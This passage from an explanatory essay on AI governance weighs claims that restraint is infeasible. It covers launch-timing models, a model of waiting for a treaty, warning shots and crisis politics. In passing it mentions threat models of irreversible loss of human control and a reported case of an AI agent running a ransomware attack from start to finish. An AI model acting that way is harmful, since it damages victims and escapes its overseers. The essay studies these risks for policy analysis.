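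Sceptics can point out that the third column of the table shows no binding rule after July that limits what a company may build. Trump has promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The companies can withdraw their own measures at any time, and Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that deadly mistakes in military AI would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider." If he is right, and if the same holds outside the military, the July attack was too mild to produce a treaty. Nobody died, and the attack fits Chatham House's conditions poorly because it hit one company's platform and did not harm the major powers equally.

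The lack of a binding rule so far is weak evidence about which reading is right, because even the fastest binding agreement compared earlier, the one after Chernobyl, took five months. The next few years will be a much better test than the first five months.

### Which estimates were wrong?

The clearest error was to underestimate AI companies' willingness to slow down. In his January essay, Amodei assumed that rival developers would build whatever Anthropic declined to build. In September, the heads of the most important rivals said they also wanted a slower pace, and OpenAI paused some of its own training. Amodei's estimate also partly reflected Anthropic's own behavior, because its refusal to slow down alone was one reason others expected a race.

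Amodei's January forecast has held up better on the actual pace of AI. He thought a slight moderation was the most anyone could hope for, and a six-week delay and a 14-day wait are slight, though they came without the common legal framework he had expected even this much to require. His claim that American policymakers would resist the simplest measures was somewhat too strong, since the White House now has six companies working to dates for audits and controls, but it remains accurate about legislation.

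Alberto's September forecast was right about the slowdown but too pessimistic about what the two governments would do instead. The Chatham House conclusion covered only binding coordination, and nothing has happened to contradict it.

Others were too optimistic, including anyone who took the promise of employee-like access for evaluators at face value in September. Anyone who expected a substantive US–China exchange by the end of November may also have been too optimistic.

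So the size of the error depends on what people were forecasting. Suppose that in January someone had given each of two events a 5% chance of happening by the end of the year: the heads of the leading American AI companies calling for a slowdown, and the US and China agreeing to a binding limit on AI. The first has happened, but the second almost certainly won't, and 5% may have been too high for it.

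Amodei still claims that restraint is infeasible, but more narrowly than he did in January. In his November essay, he no longer dismisses a substantial slowdown. He says that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that the first reason applies only to a pause that China does not join, and asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. If he would, his case that risky AI is necessary rests on a forecast about Beijing, and the events of 2026 are a reason to be less confident in such forecasts. If he would not, feasibility is not the obstacle, and he needs to defend his belief that companies can build AI safely.

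## How large must the chance of a political opening be to justify waiting?

Someone who thinks a treaty is unlikely may still be right to wait for one. Even a small yearly chance of a much safer route can outweigh the danger of waiting, if the AI is risky enough and the world without it is fairly safe. Several researchers have modelled when to launch a dangerous AI, but in their models waiting helps mainly because the AI itself becomes safer. The chance of a political opening is a separate benefit of waiting, so it needs its own term in the models.

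### Waiting for safer AI

These models include two kinds of risk. State risk comes from staying in a vulnerable condition, such as living with nuclear weapons, and it accumulates every year. Step risk comes from a single transition, such as launching a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). Waiting adds state risk but gives researchers time to reduce the step risk.

The simplest version is a model that Binder published in 2021. Let h be the background risk per year and a(t) the chance that a launch in year t would go well. The chance of surviving until year t and then launching successfully is

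e^(−ht) · a(t).

This chance rises as long as a(t) grows by a larger percentage each year than h. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that the best time to launch is when "the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard." Suppose a launch has a 90% chance of going well this year and would have a 91% chance next year. That is a proportional improvement of about 1.1%, so waiting a year is worthwhile if the background risk is lower than that.

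If research cuts the launch risk by a fixed proportion g each year and the background risk is h a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the launch risk falls to h/(h + g). With g at 10%, that threshold is about 2% if the background risk is 0.2% a year, and about 9% if it is 1% a year.

If research stalls, the rule implies that people who can only launch or keep waiting should eventually launch even a very dangerous AI, because a constant background risk will cause a catastrophe sooner or later. This is the necessity claim in its simplest form, and it follows only because the model has no third option.

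The right value of h is very uncertain. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of various existential catastrophes, meaning those that kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural disasters together pose a risk of only about 0.003% a year. The paper guesses that a year of alignment research would lower the risk from AI, starting from 50% in 2022, by about one percentage point, which is some 300 times that yearly risk. But Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8% over the century, or a little under 0.1% a year if spread evenly. The guess about alignment research is less reliable because it assumes progress at a constant rate, although going from 2% to 1% is probably much harder than going from 50% to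 49%.

### Bostrom's risky surgery

Bostrom puts numbers on his surgery comparison. He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, launching now gives people longer lives on average than never launching when

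(1 − x) · 1400 > 40,

which means that x can be as high as 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Both figures compare launching now with never launching, so they do not show how much risk is acceptable when people can launch later instead.

His next model allows for delay. People die at a rate of 2.5% a year until the launch, and research reduces the launch risk by a fixed percentage each year. The best delay is

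t\* = (1/g) · ln[p₀(m₀ + g)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk of launching today, g is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, immediate launch is best. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
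| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, but if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little. For example, if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, waiting a year would lower it only to 49.5%, while about one person in forty would die during that year.

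If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. Aversion to gambling with one's life also lengthens delays. A better quality of life after the launch usually shortens them, as does giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor, since they have less to lose and less time to wait.

The most important assumption is that only people alive today count. Bostrom states this in his subtitle and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. Because of this assumption, his rate of loss while waiting is 2.5% a year, which is the ordinary death rate and has little to do with catastrophe. If research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, his figures favour immediate launch at any risk below about 19%. Binder's rule, with a background risk of 0.2% a year, puts that limit at about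 2%. Humanity survives the deaths of individuals from ageing, but a failed launch could also prevent all future generations. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

The choice matters even for people who care little about the distant future. Bostrom says that his launch risk can be read as the expected share of the population that dies. Then a launch certain to kill 96% of people at once would be better than no launch, provided the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Most people would reject such a launch, so they must value something besides average life expectancy.

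In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, the view that AI should advance quickly, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The accelerationist description is at least partly fair, because Bostrom's practical summary is to move quickly towards AGI and slow down only at the end, though he writes that the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself.

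### What makes a pause worth having

Bostrom argues for slowing down once AGI exists because he expects safety research to be most useful then. Before that, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI, he assumes, they will make very fast progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about a year, after which the easy problems run out. He finds that the best pause at that stage often lasts from a few months to a few years. He also finds that basing the launch date on safety tests works better than fixing it in advance, because developers can launch early if the tests go well and wait longer if they go badly.

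These models account for when a pause happens but not how people bring it about. In each of them, a year of pause yields a year of safety research. Bostrom separately lists ways a pause could go wrong but does not quantify them. A pause could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again. Work could move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI would advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent.

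He thinks the least dangerous way to pause is for the leading developer to use up its own lead, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt the military. An international ban could close that loophole, but it would need strict enforcement and would be the hardest to lift. He is more hopeful about limited agreements, such as the United States and China both suspending large training runs for a fixed period and letting inspectors check that the computers are idle.

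*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how an AI company uses its computers during a pause. If it uses them all to serve customers, it learns nothing new about safety, and the models already in use remain just as dangerous. If it moves them from capability research to safety research, every later model becomes safer. In Gan's main scenario, developing top-expert AI at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing an irreversible loss of human control. The company could instead do only safety research at first. Because its supply of chips would keep growing, it could later follow the original capability schedule with a smaller share of them and use the rest for safety research. That could lower the risk to 8% while delaying each milestone by no more than a year.

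The scenario uses the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. In the scenario, if safety research were less than about 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep the monthly risk at the chosen limit of about 1% within the time allowed. So the assumption that a year's pause adds a year's worth of safety could be badly wrong in either direction.

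### Adding a political opening

In Bostrom's comparison, the patient waits for a better surgeon. A patient might also wait because regulators could approve a safer treatment. The following model adds this possibility. It is an illustration made for this reference, not a published result.

Launching the AI now has a chance p of causing catastrophe and otherwise removes the background risk, which is h a year while people wait. A political opening arrives at a rate of λ a year. It provides an alternative with the same benefits and a lower total risk, r, such as a treaty that makes the AI unnecessary or a coordinated slowdown that ends in a more careful launch. The only aim is to avoid catastrophe.

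People who wait as long as necessary will see either an opening or a catastrophe first. The opening comes first with probability λ/(λ + h), and the alternative then succeeds with probability 1 − r. Waiting is therefore better than launching now if

λ(1 − r)/(λ + h) > 1 − p.

Multiplying both sides by λ + h and collecting terms gives λ(p − r) > h(1 − p), or

λ > h(1 − p)/(p − r).

The left side of the first form is the yearly benefit of waiting, which is the chance of an opening times the risk it would remove. The right side is the yearly loss from waiting, which is the chance of a background catastrophe times the chance that a launch would have gone well.

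People might instead plan to wait for T years and then launch if no opening has come. Let w = e^(−(λ + h)T) be the chance that neither an opening nor a catastrophe happens in that time. Their chance of avoiding catastrophe is

(1 − w) · λ(1 − r)/(λ + h) + w · (1 − p).

The value of waiting up to time T, then launching if no opening has come, is a weighted average of the value of waiting indefinitely and the value of launching now. Whatever T is, it exceeds the value of launching now only if the value of waiting indefinitely does too. So if waiting a month is better than launching now, waiting ten years is better still.

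### Thresholds for different risks

Suppose that launching now has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the alternative that a political opening would allow has a 1% chance, and the background risk is 0.2% a year. Waiting is then justified if the chance of an opening is above 0.2% × 0.90/0.09, or 2% a year. If the background risk is 1% a year, this threshold rises to 10% a year. If the background risk is 0.2% a year but launching now has only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the threshold is about 20% a year, because an opening would remove only one percentage point of risk.

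The table gives the lowest opening rate that justifies waiting when the alternative has a 1% risk:

| Risk of launching now | Background risk 0.1% a year | 0.2% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 20% | 98% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 24% |
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

A small opening rate is nearly the same as the chance of an opening within a year, but a large rate is higher than that chance. For example, a rate of 98% a year means about a 62% chance of an opening within a year.

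The historical record supports a rate of at most a few per cent a year for political openings that allow a demanding agreement between rivals. That rate would justify waiting if the AI is quite dangerous and the background risk is low, but not if the AI is fairly safe or the background risk is near 1%. Conceding that the AI is very dangerous therefore makes waiting easier to justify, so defenders of the necessity claim who concede this must show either that the background risk is high or that the rate of openings is close to zero.

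Quoted estimates of p often refer to something other than launching now. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reports figures of 18% and 5% from two expert surveys, and Ord's estimate of 10% for this century. Ord assumes that people will put serious effort into safety first, so his estimate for an immediate launch would presumably be higher. The risks p and h must also refer to events of the same severity. If h includes a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, p must include AI disasters of that size.

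The alternative also has to be much safer than the AI. If the alternative's risk were 5% instead of 1%, the first threshold would rise from 2% to 3.6%. If the alternative were as dangerous as launching the AI now, no rate of political openings would justify waiting.

The model does not count delay itself as a loss. If the chance of an opening is 2% a year, the average wait is 50 years. The opening would come before a background catastrophe about 91% of the time, and the alternative would then succeed 99% of the time, so waiting has the same 90% chance of success as launching now. But most of today's adults would be dead by then. If we count only existing people and use Bostrom's life expectancies, the threshold rises from 2% to about 24% a year.

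### If a rival might launch first

So far nobody else can launch during the wait. Now suppose that rivals launch at a rate of μ a year, with a risk of catastrophe p′. Waiting can then end in an opening, a rival's launch or a background catastrophe, and it is better than launching now if

λ(p − r) > h(1 − p) + μ(p′ − p).

Suppose μ is 20% a year, so a rival launches after five years on average, and the rival's AI has a 15% risk instead of 10%. In the first example, the threshold rises from 2% to about 13%. Almost all of the increase comes from the race, since the threshold would still be about 11% without background risk.

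The rival raises the threshold only because its launch would be riskier. If its launch would be as risky as one's own, the last term is zero and the threshold returns to 2%. If its risk were 11%, the threshold would be about 4%. The case for launching first therefore rests largely on a developer's estimate of how much safer its own AI is than its competitor's, and developers have a reason to exaggerate the difference.

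A constant rate is also a crude description of a race, because a rival that is far behind can't launch next month. Gan's year of permitted delay comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Bostrom thinks any current lead is only a few months. The original 2% threshold applies while a leader is safely ahead, and the higher one applies as the lead runs out, which favours using up a lead before giving up on an agreement.

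### If the opening comes through a disaster

An opening may itself depend on a disaster, and some disasters leave nobody to sign a treaty. Let d be the chance that the event that creates the opening is terminal. The condition becomes

λ[(1 − d)(1 − r) − (1 − p)] > h(1 − p).

If d is 5%, the threshold in the first example rises from 2% to about 4.4%. If d is more than about 9%, no opening rate is high enough to justify waiting, because the risk of disaster cancels the whole advantage of the safer route. With both a 5% terminal risk and the rival above, the threshold is about 29%.

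If h already includes the chance that a crisis becomes terminal, adding d for that crisis counts the same danger twice and overstates the risk of waiting. But the model leaves out the harm from disasters that people survive. A pandemic that killed millions and led to a good treaty would count as a success.

### What the model leaves out

The model holds the risk of launching constant, whereas Binder and Bostrom let it fall during the wait. If research cuts it by a proportion g each year, the condition for waiting a little longer becomes

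λ(p − r) + gp > h(1 − p).

With a launch risk of 10% that falls by a tenth each year, research removes one percentage point of risk in the first year, while background risk adds only 0.18 points, so waiting is worthwhile even if no treaty ever comes. The opening rate becomes important when research slows or a competitor is close. In the example with a rival, research progress of this size would bring the threshold back from 13% to about 2%.

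In the model, an opening always produces the safer alternative. Real openings can close unused, so the opening rate should count only those that governments use. If openings appear at a rate of 5% a year and governments use two in five, the effective rate is 2% a year. The risk that an agreement later fails belongs in r.

An agreement may not bring all the benefits of AI either. For example, a treaty on nuclear weapons would not cure cancer. If the alternative provided 95% of the benefits of a successful launch, the first threshold would rise to about 4.4%. If it provided only 90%, launching now would be better at any opening rate.

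Nobody knows λ, and waiting provides evidence about it. Suppose people think λ is equally likely to be 1% or 10% a year. The average is 5.5%, so in the first example they should wait. But each year without an opening makes the lower figure more likely, and after about 23 such years the average would fall to the threshold of 2%, after which launching would be better. Uncertainty about λ can therefore justify a long but limited wait, which a known, constant rate never does.

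The opening rate also depends on what people do while they wait. If diplomats and engineers could raise it from 1% to 3% a year by drafting a treaty and developing ways to verify compliance, waiting would become better than launching in the first example. Effort can also backfire, as Bostrom's list of bad pauses shows. A failed campaign for a pause could discredit the people who warned of danger and lower the rate for years.

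## Should necessity judgments discount today's feasibility estimates?

If the case for waiting depends on the opening rate, a defender of the necessity claim can win the argument by saying the rate is close to zero. Most people who say so are describing present politics, which may change before anyone builds the AI. How much should we discount their estimate for that reason?

Discounting a feasibility estimate could mean raising it, on the ground that cooperation tends to turn out easier than it looks. It could also mean widening the range around it, because politics might move in either direction. People who point to the ozone treaty usually want to raise the estimate, but most of their arguments support only widening the range.

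### Estimates of the present

The simplest argument for discounting is that this year's politics are a poor guide to a programme that may run into the 2030s. The best reply is that a careful forecaster has already allowed for change. If she gives a treaty a 4% chance by 2032, that figure includes the chance of a crisis, a new president or a change of mind in Beijing, so raising it because "things may change" counts the same possibility twice. This reply seems right, and it means that only estimates that assume today's conditions will last need correcting. But few people who call a treaty infeasible give a date or a probability, so it's reasonable to suspect that they are judging it under present conditions.

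Estimates made in calm periods also miss information. If they are based on public statements, they will miss Kuran's silent supporters of change, but they will miss hidden reluctance too. A government can praise cooperation at every summit with no intention of admitting inspectors, and nobody finds out until someone asks it to accept a specific agreement. After Fukushima, support for nuclear safety in general turned out to be much wider than support for compulsory inspections. Threshold effects are therefore a reason to trust calm-period estimates less, but not a reason to think they are too low.

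### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

Suppose two AI companies would each support a slowdown only if they thought the other was at least 40% likely to do the same. If both put the chance at 20%, neither supports it, and each takes the other's silence as confirmation. If both had put it at 60%, both would have supported it. Either forecast would come true if both companies believed it, so the pessimistic forecast coming true wouldn't show that it was more accurate than the optimistic one.

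Some obstacles don't depend on expectations, though. China would still object to foreign inspectors even if American commentators became optimistic. A forecaster who raises her estimates to help the cause will also lose the trust that made them useful.

She can avoid the problem by answering two questions separately. Pablo Gilabert (2017), in *Justice and Feasibility*, distinguishes evaluative judgments, which rank outcomes as if all were achievable, from prescriptive judgments, which take the actual constraints into account. An adviser can say that a verified pause would be better than a race and, separately, that it is unlikely. Gilabert thinks the ranking is worth keeping even when the best option is not achievable, because people who keep that option in mind will notice steps towards it and be ready if it becomes feasible.

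A related worry is that the people who call a technology necessary often expect to sell it. Infeasibility claims can also serve an ideology. Sweet (2025), in *It'll Never Work!*, argues that everyday arguments that socialism is infeasible are often defective and ideologically loaded. But a motive doesn't make a claim false, and AI executives know more about their rivals' plans than most outsiders do. Campaigners for a treaty also have reasons to exaggerate its chances.

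The sensible response is to look for independent support for such a claim, as one would with testimony from an interested witness. Statements that carry some risk for the speaker deserve more weight, such as a company's public offer to accept a limit if its rivals do, since others may hold the company to it. But a company that has paid to defeat a bill can't use the bill's poor prospects as an excuse, even if it is right about them.

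### What people owe before they plead infeasibility

Gilabert argues that a hard constraint cancels a duty while a soft one only weakens it, and that people facing soft constraints may have what he calls dynamic duties. Unlike an ordinary duty, which is to bring about some outcome in present circumstances, a dynamic duty is to change the circumstances so that the outcome becomes achievable, or at least more likely. His examples include workers who campaigned for the vote and then used it to press for minimum pay and shorter hours.

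When success is unlikely, how much effort someone owes depends partly on how much they would sacrifice by trying. Gilabert imagines a psychopath who threatens to kill a man's son unless the man draws the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack. His chance is 1 in 52, but he obviously ought to pick a card, since he loses nothing by trying. For a large AI company or a rich government, drafting a treaty or funding research on verification requires so little sacrifice that it resembles picking a card. Halting all development unilaterally requires a far greater sacrifice, so a low chance of success is a serious reason not to do it.

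Gilabert's other useful case is Celeste, a gifted party leader who has held her post so long that she expects it to corrupt her. She could resist, so leading well is still feasible for her, but she may be right to hand over to a less talented colleague. Even then, Gilabert thinks she should feel regret, and that she could work on her resolve and try to change the party rules that encourage corruption. An AI company that expects to cut corners in a race is in a similar position. It may be sensible for the company to predict its own behaviour and plan around it, but it can also learn from the prediction which rules it should ask governments to impose.

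Dynamic duties affect who may use infeasibility as an excuse, but they don't change how likely an outcome is. A treaty that nobody has worked for is still unlikely, so a small country deciding how to prepare for AGI should use the low estimate of its chances, whoever is to blame for them.

Defenders of rapid AI development could borrow the idea too. Gilabert describes a choice between two reachable outcomes where only the worse one leads to the best outcome, so someone who looks only at immediate results will choose wrongly. A defender could say that the AI race is the worse first step, but that it gives democracies a lead that will later let them negotiate a safe settlement. Gilabert warns that such a step can perpetuate itself instead of leading to the next one, and that it may risk catastrophe. Both warnings apply to an AI race, in which one side's lead gives the other a reason to speed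 up.

### Worse politics and too little time

One argument against discounting today's feasibility estimates is that feasibility can fall as well as rise. In 2010, when the United States and Russia signed New START, someone who raised her estimate for nuclear arms control because "politics can change" would have moved it in the wrong direction. By 2026 the treaty had expired, and the United States had also left the World Health Organization.

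Speed is a more serious problem. Most binding agreements that followed a crisis took more than two years, and dangerous AI may arrive sooner. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is three years away, that suitable crises arrive at a rate of 20% a year, and that half of them lead to an agreement. If an agreement takes 28 months, as the ozone treaty did, only a crisis in the first eight months leaves enough time, and the chance of an agreement before dangerous AI arrives is about 6%. If it takes five months, as it did after Chernobyl, the chance is about 20%.

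In the example, a shorter lag more than triples the chance with no change in the number of crises, which shows how much preparation could matter. Five months is probably too hopeful for an AI treaty, since the Chernobyl conventions required little of governments. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes a similar point about domestic policy. It recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to govern it, because a government that waits for certainty may not have time to build that capacity.

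The three years in the example also depend partly on the developers. A company that speeds up its work leaves less time for a treaty, so it can't fairly treat the shortage of time as beyond its control. The parties can also stop before there is a treaty, as the nuclear powers did in the 1958 test moratorium.

### Will there be a warning?

Discounting would be hard to defend if it depended on a useful warning shot, because a warning has to meet several conditions before it leads to restraint. It must happen early enough for people to respond. They must feel its effects, notice them over a short period and find them surprising. They must also blame AI, conclude that its development should slow down, and have a policy ready. The most commonly discussed events each seem likely to fail on at least one count:

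| Possible event | Why it might alarm people | Why it might not lead to restraint |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps someone start a pandemic | Sudden and deadly | Investigators may never trace it to AI, and governments may want AI to find treatments |
| AI-run cyberattack on fuel or power supplies | Disrupts daily life | People are used to cyberattacks and may want AI for defence |
| Police turn armed robots on a crowd | Frightening footage | Drones have become familiar, and people may blame the police |
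| AI gives one army a large advantage | Alarms its rivals | Much of it is secret, and other armies will want the same |

The 2021 cyberattack on the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline got far more attention than a 2015 attack on Ukraine's power supply, although it was less sophisticated. The 2015 attack cut off power to about 230,000 people for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security world. In 2021 criminals locked the pipeline company's billing systems but never touched the pipeline's controls. The company shut down the pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States, and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. Drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

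Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, give a deeper reason to expect ambiguity. They believe that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, without first making a failed attempt that people could survive and learn from. Any earlier disaster would therefore come from a much weaker system, and companies could say that it proved nothing about superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, they imagine AI companies responding with a new necessity claim, that they must "rush ahead to build a better pandemic-defense AI."

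They also point to COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some experts worried about gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more lethal or contagious. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, gain-of-function research continued largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025, and the issue had become more politicized, although one might have expected even a small chance of a laboratory origin to lead governments to ban the riskiest experiments.

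Their pessimism may be slightly overstated. They described the public's response to earlier signs of AI misbehaviour as a collective shrug, but the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 helped prompt rival chief executives to call for a slower pace. But other signs that summer went almost unnoticed. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, even most people in AI policy missed a July report by the security firm Sysdig on JadePuffer, which may be the first documented case of an AI agent running a ransomware attack from start to finish.

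People who hope for a warning shot also face a moral objection, since they are hoping for the kind of harm they want to prevent. The hope can also make them passive. If an AI running intensive-care equipment caused several thousand deaths, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, and by the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have stopped following the story. Only those who already understood the danger would recognize the deaths as a warning, so persuasion has to come before the disaster.

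This objection counts against a strategy of waiting for disaster, but not against the forecast. People can plan for a crisis without hoping for one, as public-health officials do with epidemics.

### Can governments act without a disaster?

The absence of a warning shot matters less if governments can restrain AI without one. Concern about AI has grown for years and grew quickly in 2026. Job losses could turn voters against the technology even if nobody loses control of it, and open letters and minor incidents can draw attention to the risk.

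The usual comparisons may also be misleading. Politicians could wait for a disaster before regulating oil tankers or nuclear plants because the disaster was unlikely to kill them. A superintelligence might kill everyone, including heads of government. If politicians came to believe this, they might treat AI like the threat of war with a powerful rival, which governments prepare for without waiting for the first attack.

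Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent, and the evidence from them is mixed. A few governments understood the danger before anyone had detonated a bomb, and after the war the American and Soviet governments both said they wanted nuclear disarmament. But the governments that understood the danger early responded by building bombs, and the disarmament talks failed. Leaders who grasp how powerful a technology is may well decide that they need it first. The argument also depends on abstract predictions frightening people as much as events can, which is doubtful. The Antarctic and outer space treaties show that governments can act before a disaster, though the governments that signed them gave up little.

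### Crises that lead to bad policy

A crisis can also make a harmful response possible. On 11 September 2001, terrorists based mainly in Afghanistan attacked the United States. In March 2003, the United States invaded Iraq, which had nothing to do with the attacks. In *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, Shlegeris (2025) asks how this happened and what it implies for a crisis involving AI.

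George W. Bush had campaigned for president on a "humble" foreign policy and against nation-building. A group of Republicans had been calling for the overthrow of Iraq's government since the late 1990s, but it was one faction among several, and Shlegeris thinks there was no chance of an invasion before the September 11 attacks. Afterwards, the faction's view that hostile states were a threat and that America should use its power against them seemed to fit the moment. Officials wrongly convinced themselves and much of the public that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The occupation was also badly run, and dismissing most of the Iraqi army was one of its early mistakes.

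Shlegeris concludes that a shock strengthens whichever prepared faction has an outlook that roughly fits it, even if the faction's preferred policy has little to do with the event. He also notes that officials, not the public, came up with the idea of invading Iraq. Others put more weight on American interest in Iraq's oil, but that explanation also involves an aim that existed before the opportunity to pursue it.

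An AI crisis could therefore strengthen either people who want a treaty or people who want to race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 strengthened those who wanted to race. Americans had known vaguely about Soviet rockets, but the satellite frightened them. Within a year Congress had passed a large education bill to train more scientists, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. If a Chinese company released a model far ahead of anything in the United States, the American response would probably look more like the response to Sputnik than like the Montreal Protocol.

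Yudkowsky and Soares take some encouragement from Iraq, since politicians might likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence if enough of them were prepared beforehand. That is possible, but a ban adopted this way could be as badly designed as the occupation. Good plans help only if the people in charge use them, and the Pentagon largely ignored the State Department's preparations for governing post-war Iraq.

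### Optimism or a wider range?

Together, these arguments give little support to the idea that cooperation is generally easier than it looks. They do show that politics can change a lot in either direction and that few people foresee when, so the right correction to today's feasibility estimates is to widen their range.

Allowing for a wider range of political conditions still raises very low estimates. Suppose a treaty has a 5% chance if today's politics persist. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that politics get worse, which would rule the treaty out, and a 10% chance that they improve, which would raise its chance to 50%. The overall chance is then 8.5%. It rises even though politics are twice as likely to get worse as to improve, because a 5% estimate can fall by at most five percentage points.

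Allowing for sudden political shifts lowers high feasibility estimates, just as it raises low ones. If some arrangement looks 80% likely today, and the same shifts would cut that to 10% or raise it to 95%, the overall chance is about 68%. Necessity claims depend on high estimates as well as low ones. A developer that says it must build AI before a hostile state does is usually assuming that it can keep its lead, that thieves won't copy its model, and that its government will let it use the lead to work on safety. Those are political forecasts too, and they involve soft constraints. Anyone who discounts the pessimism about treaties should discount this optimism as well, and a defender of the necessity claim who accepts neither correction is assuming that political conditions won't change.

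Sometimes the range is so wide that nobody can defend any probability. Gilabert suggests that when the stakes are extremely high, it may be right to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is less helpful for AI because the worst outcome may be extinction whether we build the system or leave the world exposed to engineered pandemics or a more careless developer, so even a rough estimate of the probabilities is more useful than none.

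### A procedure for judging a necessity claim

Climate researchers have met the same problem. Jewell and Cherp (2020), in *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, break it down into three questions: feasibility of what, when and where, and for whom. Their later review, *The feasibility of climate action*, adds that a good assessment should consider the agency of its audience, since the reader may be able to change the thing under assessment. For AI, a procedure along these lines would have five steps:

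1. Name the alternative and the date by which it would have to take effect.
2. Estimate its chance of success if the relevant actors make a serious effort, and separately the chance that they will.
3. Give a range, with a reason for each end.
4. List the events that would trigger a review, including some that would lower the estimate.
5. Record what the person making the claim has done to make the alternative feasible, and what they have done to obstruct it.

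Suppose that at the end of 2026 an American company says it must build a system that it thinks has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, because the United States and China will never agree to limit large training runs. The company expects to finish the system by the end of 2029. The alternative to building it is a verified limit on training runs that is in force by that date, so the company's "never" becomes a forecast that someone can check.

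For the second step, the company might give the limit a 12% chance if both governments and the leading developers worked hard for it, and 2% if they carried on as now. If it sees a 20% chance of that effort, the overall chance is 4%. The company should use the 4% to predict what will happen, but it should also publish the 12%, which better measures what it and others could achieve. Gilabert usefully separates deciding to act, acting, and getting the result. Officials in Washington may fail at deciding, while a company already willing to negotiate may fail only at getting the result.

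The historical record suggests a yearly rate of roughly 0.5% to 4%, or 1.5% to 11% over three years. The low end should probably be lower, because rivals have rarely opened their most secret work to each other so quickly. The high end is plausible if verification improves and the two governments build on their new dialogue. A fair three-year range might therefore be from under 1% to about 12%.

The company's central figure of 4% equals about 1.4% a year, and the top of its range equals a little over 4% a year. With a background risk of 0.2% a year, the threshold for waiting was 2% a year, which lies between those two figures, so the answer is uncertain. With a close and less careful rival, the threshold was about 13% a year, above the company's whole range. The company's case therefore depends less on China's attitude to treaties than on the claims that a rival is close behind and would be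 less careful, and that a delay would do little for safety research. The company may not have defended either claim.

Events that should raise the estimate include a joint American and Chinese test of an advanced model, a reliable way to check from outside what a data centre is doing, or a major competitor's offer to accept a binding limit. The end of the dialogue or a blockade of Taiwan should lower it. A rival catching up should also prompt a review, because the company would have less time. The company should name who will carry out the reviews and hold one every six months regardless, because gradual change may never trigger one. Deciding this in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient event. Governments would need their own monitoring. IST's *Q&A* (2026) presents a framework from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think-tank, for tracking warning signs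 that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers.

The last step requires the company to list what it has spent on verification research, which bills it has supported and opposed, and whether it has told both governments that it would accept a limit if its rivals did. Companies could pad this record with easy gestures, so outsiders should look for entries that place a burden on the company, such as an offer to admit inspectors. If the company has spent more on lobbying against the limit than on making it enforceable, it may still be right that the treaty is unlikely, but it can't claim it had no choice.
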